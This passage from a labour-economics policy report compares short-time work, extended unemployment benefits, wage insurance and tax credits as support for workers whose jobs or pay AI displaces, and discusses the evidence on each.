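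This would protect her very well against hours-based underemployment for about ten months, since $24,960 of entitlement would last 43 weeks at $576 a week. It would also give her no financial reason to work a 20th hour, and good reason to refuse a full-time job paying less than $1,280 a week while the money lasted. A gentler rule, such as a smaller benefit that falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, would cost her some income at 22 hours but reward her for working more.

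### Sharing the work instead of cutting jobs

Partial benefits help workers after a layoff, while short-time work is meant to prevent layoffs by having the firm cut everyone's hours and the state replace part of the lost pay.

Suppose an office employs ten clerks at $1,280 a week each, and its work falls by a fifth. The firm can dismiss two of them, who then claim $640 a week each in unemployment benefits. Or it can put all ten on a four-day week, so that each earns $1,024 and receives a fifth of the full benefit, $128.

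| | Two layoffs | Ten on four days |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's wage bill | $10,240 | $10,240 |
| Benefits the state pays | $1,280 | $1,280 |
| Income of each clerk | $1,280 for eight, $640 for two | $1,152 for all ten |

The totals are the same, but under short-time work nobody loses more than 10 percent. The firm keeps people who know its business, and they keep their specific skills. The firm may pay more for health insurance because it covers ten staff instead of eight.

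Laying off two of the ten workers adds two people to both U-3 and U-6. Putting all ten on a four-day week adds nobody to U-3, but it can add all ten to U-6, because they want full-time hours and a 32-hour week counts as part-time in the US. A short-time work scheme that prevents layoffs can therefore raise measured underemployment.

Germany's *Kurzarbeit* is the best-known short-time work scheme. In normal times, a firm can apply when at least a third of its staff lose more than 10 percent of their pay in a month because of a temporary and unavoidable fall in work. The state pays 60 percent of the lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents. Someone cut from five days a week to four keeps about 92 percent of their usual take-home pay. Support normally lasts up to 12 months, though governments have often extended it. About 1.5 million Germans were on short time at the peak in 2009, and nearly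 6 million in April 2020.

More than half of American states have a work-sharing scheme, called short-time compensation in federal law, within unemployment insurance. Firms can cut workers' hours by 10 to 60 percent, and the workers get the same percentage of their unemployment benefit. In 2009 the schemes covered well under 1 percent of American workers. In 2020 Congress funded grants to expand them, but it later withdrew the money states had not committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

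### How many jobs short-time work saves

In 2009 German output fell by about 5 percent, but unemployment hardly rose. Short-time work gets much of the credit, but firms also cut hours by having workers use up overtime they had banked in earlier years. Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt argued in 2011 that many firms had few people to dismiss because they had hired cautiously in the preceding boom.

An OECD study by Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn estimated that short-time work saved a little over 200,000 German jobs. If 1.5 million people lost a third of their hours, the state was subsidising the equivalent of about 500,000 full-time jobs. On those figures, more than half of the money went to jobs that firms would have kept anyway.

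Whether short-time work saves jobs seems to depend on the size of the shock to the firm. Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that in France during the 2008–2009 recession it saved jobs in firms whose revenue had collapsed but only cut hours in firms with milder losses. Almut Balleer and colleagues found that Germany's standing rules, which firms can count on in advance, saved jobs cheaply, but the more generous terms governments added during recessions had no effect. A later German study by Christina Brinkmann and colleagues found no lasting employment gain from extending the maximum duration of short-time work from six months to twelve.

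Researchers also disagree about whether short-time work saves jobs after the subsidy ends. In Switzerland, Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler compared firms that officials approved for short-time work with firms they rejected, and found that the scheme prevented dismissals rather than just delaying them. The savings in unemployment benefits may have covered its cost. In Italy, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that short-time work preserved many jobs while the subsidy lasted but had no effect on employment once it ended. The Italian firms tended to be less productive even before the subsidy, and their difficulties were lasting. The scheme also kept workers from moving to better firms nearby.

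### When the work does not return

The Italian result is more relevant to AI. Short-time work is worthwhile only if demand for the workers' skill comes back. If an AI system does 80 percent of the insurer's claims work, the ten clerks would each be down to one day a week. American rules would not allow a cut that deep. German rules would, but only if the loss of work were temporary, which it is not. If officials approved the scheme anyway, the firm would still have eight surplus clerks when it ended, each with a year less to benefit from a new career.

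Short-time work can still help in a slower decline. If the work shrinks by 10 percent a year, retirements and resignations may reduce the staff almost as fast, and shorter hours can make up the difference.

Germany has two schemes for permanent changes in a firm's jobs. A firm that abolishes jobs for good can move the workers into a separate "transfer company" for up to a year, where they get the same payment as on short time while they train and look for work elsewhere. Since April 2024 the state has also replaced part of the pay of employees who retrain to stay with a firm going through structural change, provided the firm pays for the course and has an agreement with its staff. This second scheme is too new for anyone to have followed the trainees' earnings for long.

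In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests an American equivalent, a multi-year tax credit for firms that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles. The requirement to change roles rules out paying firms to keep people in jobs without a future. Officials would have to judge whether a role was substantially different, and Anthropic lists fraud and propping up unproductive firms as risks.

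### Why the triggers may not fire

Jobs are harder to find in a recession, so benefits ought to last longer then. In the US, the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Every state must start it when the "insured unemployment rate" reaches 5 percent and is at least a fifth above its level in the same season of the two previous years. States can also use the ordinary unemployment rate, with thresholds of 6.5 percent for 13 weeks and 8 percent for 20. Equitable Growth blames these triggers for the programme's very limited role in past recessions. Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times.

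The insured unemployment rate is the number of people drawing benefits divided by the number of jobs that the insurance covers. It was 1.2 percent in May 2026, according to FRED's *Insured Unemployment Rate* (2026), when the ordinary unemployment rate was a little over 4 percent. If that ratio held, ordinary unemployment would have to rise to about 17 percent before the insured rate reached 5 percent. The gap narrows in recessions, relative to the ordinary rate, because a larger share of the unemployed have been laid off. But the insured rate can also fall while unemployment rises. In Florida, unemployment rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent during 2025, while the number of people collecting benefits fell by 12.8 percent.

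A better count of the unemployed would still leave out downgrading. A claims handler who takes the hotel job reduces both rates. The number of job losses it takes to reach a threshold is:

job losses needed = rise in the unemployment rate ÷ share of displaced workers who stay unemployed

The bill's sponsors would allow 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Starting from 4 percent, with nothing else changing, the numbers per 1,000 people in the labour force are:

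| Share of displaced workers who stay unemployed | Job losses to reach 8.5% | Job losses to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 67 |
| 50% | 90 | 120 |
| 18% | 250 | 333 |
| 10% | 450 | 600 |

The 18 percent comes from the January 2026 survey of Americans who had lost long-held jobs in the previous three years. At that share, a quarter of the labour force would have to lose their jobs before the longer benefits began. In practice the benefits would begin sooner, because worse jobs would fill up well before then and displaced office workers would push other people into unemployment. But a smaller shock, such as one that moved 30 workers in every 1,000 into worse jobs, would do a great deal of damage without coming near any of these thresholds. In Florida it would not lengthen ordinary benefits either, because the state adds weeks only when its unemployment rate passes 5 percent.

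Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* favours triggers for "rapid-onset unemployment", which respond to the speed of a rise. The best-known is the economist Claudia Sahm's, which signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. It is far more sensitive, since the 50 lost jobs per 1,000 in the earlier example raised U-3 by exactly half a point even though only five people stayed unemployed. The same losses spread over four years would probably never trigger it, and the evidence on hiring since 2022 looks more like a slow change than a sudden one.

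### Anthropic's tiers and Equitable Growth's plan

Anthropic's framework sorts American policy into tiers by the unemployment rate, which Anthropic calls the primary trigger because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main income support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with heavy churn | Capital accounts; wage insurance |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits; payments to people who have exhausted them and to new entrants who cannot find work |
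| 3 | Above past peaks | Larger versions of the above, extended to underemployed workers; possibly new taxes and a universal income |

In Anthropic's Tier 1, AI is "steadily compressing the value of skills" while the headline figures look normal. Anthropic asks governments to watch underemployment, wages and labour's share of income as well, and it includes wage insurance, the measure aimed most directly at people in lower-paid work, in this first tier. But it gives no level of underemployment or wage loss at which policy should change. Underemployed workers get relief only in Tier 3, when unemployment is higher than the country has ever sustained. If most displaced people find worse jobs, unemployment might never reach that level. New entrants have to wait until unemployment reaches about 10 percent, although the most evidence of harm so far is for them.

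The framework also distinguishes a temporary shock from an enduring loss of demand for labour, and this distinction may be more useful than the tiers. A temporary shock calls for support that ends with it, while an enduring loss calls for permanent measures. Anthropic warns that some early measures could do harm if the loss is enduring, by tying income more closely to employment. At the start, the unemployment rate does not show which case applies.

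Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) starts from the premise that uncertainty about AI does not justify failing to enact policies that can help workers today. This approach is sounder for underemployment because a rule already in force does not have to wait for a national statistic. The argument for waiting is cost, since many people who would benefit from permanent rules would have managed without them.

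Governments could also build a trigger that responds to downgrading. States could use the quarterly earnings records they already hold to publish the share of former claimants who have returned to work but earn at least 20 percent less than before. This measure would lag by several months and miss people who never claimed benefits. It could also rise for reasons other than AI, but that hardly matters for a trigger.

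### General insurance or a scheme for AI

Several groups oppose creating programs specifically for workers displaced by AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that nobody knows which workers those will be. A decade ago, a government might have set up wage or training subsidies for radiologists, who turned out not to need them. Unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states and pays people who lose their jobs, whether or not AI caused the loss.

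The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* raises two concerns about a stand-alone AI scheme: who would be eligible and whether Congress would renew it. Trade Adjustment Assistance had trouble with both. Most of Wyden's bill applies regardless of why workers lost their jobs, but it includes "Transition Wages", up to 26 more weeks of support for people who retrain after technology displaces them. To award Transition Wages, officials would again have to establish why each claimant lost their job.

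A general scheme can still target people like the claims handler. Benefits could last longer for anyone who had held the same job for ten years or whose occupation is shrinking in their area. These rules would also cover a steelworker, and nobody would have to investigate why either of them lost their job. The drawback is that the scheme would also pay some people who would have found good work quickly.

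Unemployment insurance payments stop once a displaced worker takes a full-time job, however badly it pays. In the present economy, with 4 percent unemployment, this is a larger weakness than the one raised by readers of The Argument's essay, who objected that the insurance lasts about half a year and requires people to apply for jobs. Those rules make little sense if AI can do any job more cheaply than a person, so the objection is fair for Anthropic's third tier.

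## Wage insurance and other support for people in lower-paid work

Unemployment insurance stops when a displaced worker takes a full-time job. If that job pays less than her old one, under wage insurance the government pays her part of the difference for a limited time. Wandner (2016), in *Wage Insurance as a Policy Option in the United States*, describes wage insurance as a way to get permanently displaced workers back into work quickly and fairly. Economists have proposed it for American workers since the 1980s, but Congress has offered it only to people who lost jobs to foreign trade.

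Private insurers do not sell wage insurance. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), the main study of the American scheme, suggests one reason is that people who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager buyers, so insurers would have to charge prices that put off everyone else.

### What the American scheme paid

The scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), and workers could choose it instead of training. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021), it paid:

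yearly payment = 0.5 × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay), up to $10,000 in total over two years

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual eligibility* (2025) limits wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to people aged 50 or over whose new job pays no more than $50,000 a year. The job must be full-time, unless the worker is also taking a TAA course. In Connecticut, full-time means at least 35 hours a week across one or more jobs, according to the State of Connecticut's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA)*. The two-year eligibility period starts when the worker finds a job or when her unemployment benefits run out, whichever comes first. If her benefits end after six months and she finds work after twelve, she has 18 months of wage insurance left.

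Suppose a 55-year-old earned $45,000 a year before imports closed his factory, and now earns $33,000. Wage insurance pays him half of the $12,000 gap, or $500 a month, so he reaches the $10,000 cap after 20 months. With these payments, his income is $39,000 in the first year and $37,000 in the second, then falls to $33,000. If his pay never recovers, the payments replace one twelfth of the wages he loses over ten years.

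This is what the same rules would give some other workers over 50, if they too had lost their jobs to trade:

| | Old pay | New pay | Loss over two years | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pay cut | $40,000 | $34,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Claims handler, full time at the hotel | $66,560 | $39,520 | $54,080 | $10,000 |
| Claims handler, 22 hours in an office | $66,560 | $36,608 | $59,904 | $0 |
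| Software developer | $120,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The scheme covered small losses fairly well but large ones poorly. Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600 each, and 85 percent of recipients never reached the cap. It paid nothing to people whose only problem was working too few hours.

It also did not depend on whether the new job used the worker's skills. If another insurer hired the claims handler for the same work at $24 an hour, she would earn $49,920 a year and qualify for the full $10,000, even though she would not be underemployed. A raise of five cents an hour would put her over the $50,000 limit and end the payments.

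### Workers just over and just under 50

Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the age rule to measure the effect of offering wage insurance. Workers who were just over 50 when a plant laid them off could claim it at once, while colleagues just under 50 could not, and the two groups were otherwise nearly identical. They linked TAA records to earnings records from 24 states and the District of Columbia, covering 76,500 workers, most of them laid off between 2009 and 2013. They left out people who turned 50 soon after the layoff, because those people could claim later.

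Another rule changes at the same age. Americans qualify for disability benefits more easily from 50, so some people of that age stop working whether or not they can get wage insurance. To allow for this, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose petitions for TAA the Labor Department had refused. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not claim wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, the changes at age 50 were:

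| | Approved workers | Refused workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | +16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | +14.1 points |

The last column gives the estimated effect of wage insurance. About half of the estimate comes from the drop in employment among refused workers, so it is too high if approved workers would have had a smaller drop without the insurance. But disability rules loosen again at 55, while wage insurance rules stay the same, and employment among approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among refused workers at 50. This is good evidence that the adjustment for the drop among refused workers is about right.

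Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by between 8 and 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned an average of $18,260 more than ineligible workers, who earned $68,630. This 27 percent gain excludes the insurance payments. The main sample includes only the kinds of firms whose workers were likely to use the scheme, and the estimated gain ranges from about $12,000 to $22,000 depending on how strictly the firms are selected.

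About two thirds of the gain came from working more. Ineligible workers were out of work for an average of nearly 18 months after the layoff, and eligible workers for about three months less. Wage insurance did not change the share of workers who eventually found a job, which was about 80 percent in both groups. The rest came from higher earnings among people in work, mostly in the fourth year.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, also found that eligibility raised employment in the short run. Its long-run results suggest that wage insurance and TAA training may have had similar effects on employment and earnings, and wage insurance costs much less than two years of training and benefits.

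### Whether it paid for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the scheme saved the government roughly $7,700 for each eligible worker, including those who never claimed. It probably cost about $2,970 per eligible worker in payments and $149 in administration, while the government gained about $10,800 from higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

More than half of the gain came from paying less in benefits, and that saving would be smaller in a scheme open to everyone. Workers covered by TAA could draw benefits for up to 130 weeks if they trained, so getting someone back to work after 15 months instead of 18 saved about $5,000. In most states an ordinary claimant's benefits end after six months, so the same earlier return would save nothing. The extra taxes alone would still exceed the cost, but by much less.

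The calculation also assumes that the scheme affected nobody else. That is reasonable here, because the scheme covered fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new claims for unemployment insurance and employers did not know which applicants were eligible. If every displaced office worker had wage insurance, a hotel could offer receptionists $18 an hour instead of $19, knowing that the state would make up half the difference. Some insured workers would also take jobs that other people would otherwise have got.

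### Smaller effects in Canada and Germany

In the mid-1990s, Canada tested a more generous version in the Earnings Supplement Project, which enrolled 8,144 people in five cities who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years. Half of them, chosen by lottery, could claim 75 percent of any fall in pay, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week, if they found a job of at least 30 hours a week within 26 weeks. Payments stopped two years after the offer.

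*Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010), a talk by the head of the organisation that ran the trial, reports that the offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within the six months by 4.4 percentage points. Fifteen months after the lottery, average earnings were 4.6 percent lower in the group with the offer, and the offer had hardly changed the time people spent on unemployment benefits. It cost the government a net $1,340 per person.

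Of every 100 people with the offer, about 60 did not find a job in time and 30 found one that paid less than their old job. Only 20 of those 30 collected the money. Even if the 20 included everyone who returned to work because of the offer, at least 15 of them would probably have found full-time work anyway. They still benefited, since they received an average of $8,705 over 64 weeks.

Germany's scheme for displaced workers aged 50 or over paid half of the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but few people used it. Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, sent brochures about the scheme to randomly selected eligible men. The brochures raised awareness by 20 percentage points and increased take-up, but van den Berg and colleagues found no positive effects for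 men aged 50 to 54. Hyman and colleagues describe the German estimates as noisy, because take-up stayed low even among men who got the brochure.

They blame the rules for the weaker results abroad. The Canadian deadline excluded anyone who needed more than 26 weeks to find work. In the American study, over 30 percent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than that. The American scheme had the same deadline in its pilot phase, before 2009, and few people claimed then either. German workers had to apply before they started the new job, a requirement that is easy to miss.

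The workers differed too. The Americans were around 50 and typically out of work for well over a year, so there was more unemployment to cut. The Canadians were of all ages, and many found work quickly without help. The Canadian lottery is also a more direct test than the American comparison of workers of different ages. For a displaced 40-year-old in an economy with 4 percent unemployment, the true effect on employment is probably closer to the Canadian 4 percentage points than to the American 16.

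### Speed against downgrading

The main objection to wage insurance is that it gives people more money the less their new job pays. Without it, the bookkeeper who was offered a $700-a-week shop job would be better off over 100 weeks holding out for her old $1,000 a week if the search took less than 50 weeks. Wage insurance would add $150 a week to the shop job until it had paid $10,000, raising her total from that job from $70,000 to $80,000. Searching would then leave her better off only if it took less than 33 weeks. If she expects to search for 40 weeks, the insurance changes her best choice from holding out to taking the shop job.

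It also gives her less reason to move up afterwards, because each extra dollar she earns reduces the payment by 50 cents. Germany's lower rate in the second year eases this problem, and Voyer suggests a supplement that shrinks over time for the same reason.

The reply is that long searches often end in worse jobs anyway, as the German research on longer unemployment benefits found. In the American study, people who found work after one quarter recovered more of their old pay than people who took two, though some of the faster group may have been stronger candidates. But if waiting itself lowers pay, an insured worker who settles for less than she had hoped can still do as well as she would have by holding out.

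The American results mostly support the reply. In their first full quarter back at work, eligible workers earned $338 more than ineligible ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not go to employers that usually pay less, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than about 3 percent. They kept their first new job at least as long as ineligible workers did, and there was no sign that people held their pay just below the $50,000 limit.

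These results do not rule out some downgrading. The margin of error on pay runs from about 11 percent less to 20 percent more, which includes a loss the size of Canada's 4.6 percent. Canadian participants told interviewers that the supplement did not make them search harder or sooner, but did lead them to consider entry-level jobs in their own or other fields. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) also found little effect on how people searched. Wage insurance therefore probably leads a few people to take worse jobs, but in the American case the benefit of returning to work sooner outweighed that harm over four years.

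Supporters of wage insurance also hoped it would help people move into growing industries and learn on the job. Hyman and colleagues found no sign of this. About 63 percent of workers had changed industry within three years whether or not they were eligible, and eligible workers were no more likely to move to another county. Younger workers might respond more, since they have longer to benefit from starting again, but the American scheme never covered them.

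A re-employment bonus avoids rewarding low pay, because it gives a fixed sum to anyone who finds a job quickly. The bonuses tested in American trials had much smaller effects on employment than wage insurance, but they were only about a tenth as large as the average wage insurance payment. A bonus would also give the claims handler the same amount as someone whose pay had not fallen.

According to Voyer, an earnings supplement can reliably compensate people for part of their loss, but governments should not expect it to shorten unemployment much. This distinction matters for AI because displaced office workers in a tight labour market would find some job anyway, so they mostly need the compensation.

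### Tax credits and other in-work benefits

Tax credits top up low earnings, so they miss most middle earners whose pay has fallen. Under the 2025 rules for the American earned income tax credit, a single person without children gets nothing if they earn more than about $19,100 a year. The 55-year-old whose pay fell from $45,000 to $33,000 earned far more than that in both jobs.

Parents get more help from the credit. A single parent with one child can receive it on earnings up to about $50,400, so the same fall in pay would raise it from about $870 to $2,790. The increase replaces 16 percent of the lost pay, compared with 50 percent under wage insurance, but the credit has no two-year limit and the parent doesn't have to show why the old job ended. A parent whose spouse earned $60,000 would get no credit before or after the pay cut.

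The credit also arrives late, because the government pays it once a year after people file their taxes. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) proposes monthly payments. Britain's Universal Credit already pays monthly, to people in and out of work, but it also depends on household income, and households with more than £16,000 in savings are ineligible. Many displaced office workers would not qualify because of their household's income or savings.

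Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, a trial for single parents on welfare, fell between the two approaches. Participants who found full-time work within a year received half of the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark. Hyman and colleagues note that the project's effects on employment and earnings were very similar to those of American wage insurance, and that it also paid for itself. In-work benefits can therefore get people into jobs, but a fixed benchmark helps someone whose pay drops to $20,000 a year far more than someone whose pay drops from $66,000 to $40,000.

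### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

The American scheme lapsed with the rest of TAA, and only Congress can restore it, according to the US Department of Labor. Several people and companies have since proposed wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. The economist Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that combines longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, a second tier would guarantee people an income. Anthropic includes wage insurance among the early measures it proposes. OpenAI published a plan in which wage insurance and cash payments would start automatically once displacement passed set thresholds, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's Plan to Save Your Job*.

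Congress has been slower to take up the idea. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 aimed at AI's effects on work, and their main priorities were better data and training. A House bill from September 2026 would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the units of text that their models process, and spend the money on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. As *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes it, the bill would not help someone whose pay fell while unemployment stayed low.

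If wage insurance covered every cause of job loss, a rough estimate from the January 2026 survey of displaced Americans is that it would have 290,000 new claimants a year, counting people who went from a long-held full-time job to a full-time job at lower pay. They would cost about $1.6 billion a year at the old scheme's average payment of $5,600, or about $2.9 billion at $10,000 each, before any savings on benefits or extra tax revenue. If AI added a million claimants, they would cost another $5.6 billion to $10 billion, compared with about $23 billion to put the same number of people through Year Up.

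Those sums are based on the old limits, which would leave out many well-paid office workers. Raising the limits is expensive, since paying the claims handler half of her loss for two full years would cost $27,040. A government could instead keep the cap and accept that the scheme would replace only a small part of a large loss.

No version of wage insurance helps people who have no previous wage, such as graduates who were never hired. Freelancers are also hard to cover because they decide when to bill their clients, so an official could not easily tell a fall in pay from a late invoice. Palagashvili (2026) reports in *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that between 2022–2023 and 2025 the number of people working for themselves without employees rose by 20 percent in the ten occupations most exposed to AI and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Some of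 the new freelancers may have lost jobs, and others may have seen an opportunity.

### Proving that AI caused the loss

A scheme only for workers displaced by AI needs a way to identify them. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers, their union, their employer or their state could file a petition, and investigators decided whether trade had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs it named. According to the Congressional Research Service, trade had to be an important cause but "not necessarily more important than any other cause". Investigators looked for falling sales alongside rising imports of a similar product, work that had moved abroad, or a supplier or customer that had lost business in one of those ways. They could demand confidential records from firms. Over the programme's life, they approved about 61 percent of petitions.

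Suppose the insurer had also lost a fifth of its customers in the year it bought the AI system. That loss alone would have led it to dismiss two of its ten clerks, but it dismissed eight. Under the TAA test all eight would qualify, because AI was an important cause of the layoffs. A stricter test would have to exclude the two who would have lost their jobs anyway, but nobody could identify them.

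The evidence is also thinner for AI than for trade. Customs records show how much of a product enters the country, and factories abroad are easy to identify, but a firm can start using AI by changing a software subscription. If an insurer that uses no AI closes because a rival uses AI to charge less, the insurer's staff have lost their jobs to AI, but the proof is in the rival's accounts. And if a firm shrinks a team over five years by not replacing people who leave, there is no layoff to investigate.

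Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes accusations that firms engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs to hide earlier over-hiring and impress investors. If blaming AI exposed firms to a tax, they would instead have an incentive to understate its role. Several states and members of Congress have proposed laws that would make employers disclose AI-related layoffs, but GovAI questions whether layoffs can be reliably attributed to AI.

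National statistics cannot settle individual cases either. Palagashvili points out that government surveys of firms' AI use are not routinely linked to records of their hiring, departures and pay. The measured share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 percent when the Census Bureau asked about use "in any business function" instead of in producing goods or services. Palagashvili recommends linking the surveys to workers' earnings records, which would let researchers compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. Researchers could then find, for example, that firms with AI shed 5 percent more clerks than similar firms without it, but not whether a particular clerk would have kept their job without AI.

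The Labor Department also loses its power to rule on petitions whenever the law lapses. During such a lapse in December 2024, 995 petitions for TAA covering 150,058 workers were awaiting a ruling, according to the fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024).

The alternative is to insure the loss of pay whatever caused it, which would cost the $1.6 billion to $2.9 billion a year estimated above. State unemployment offices already check that claimants did not quit, and their earnings records would show both the old and new pay. Most states would have to start recording hours, because otherwise a clerk who chose a shorter week to look after a parent could claim as if her pay had been cut.
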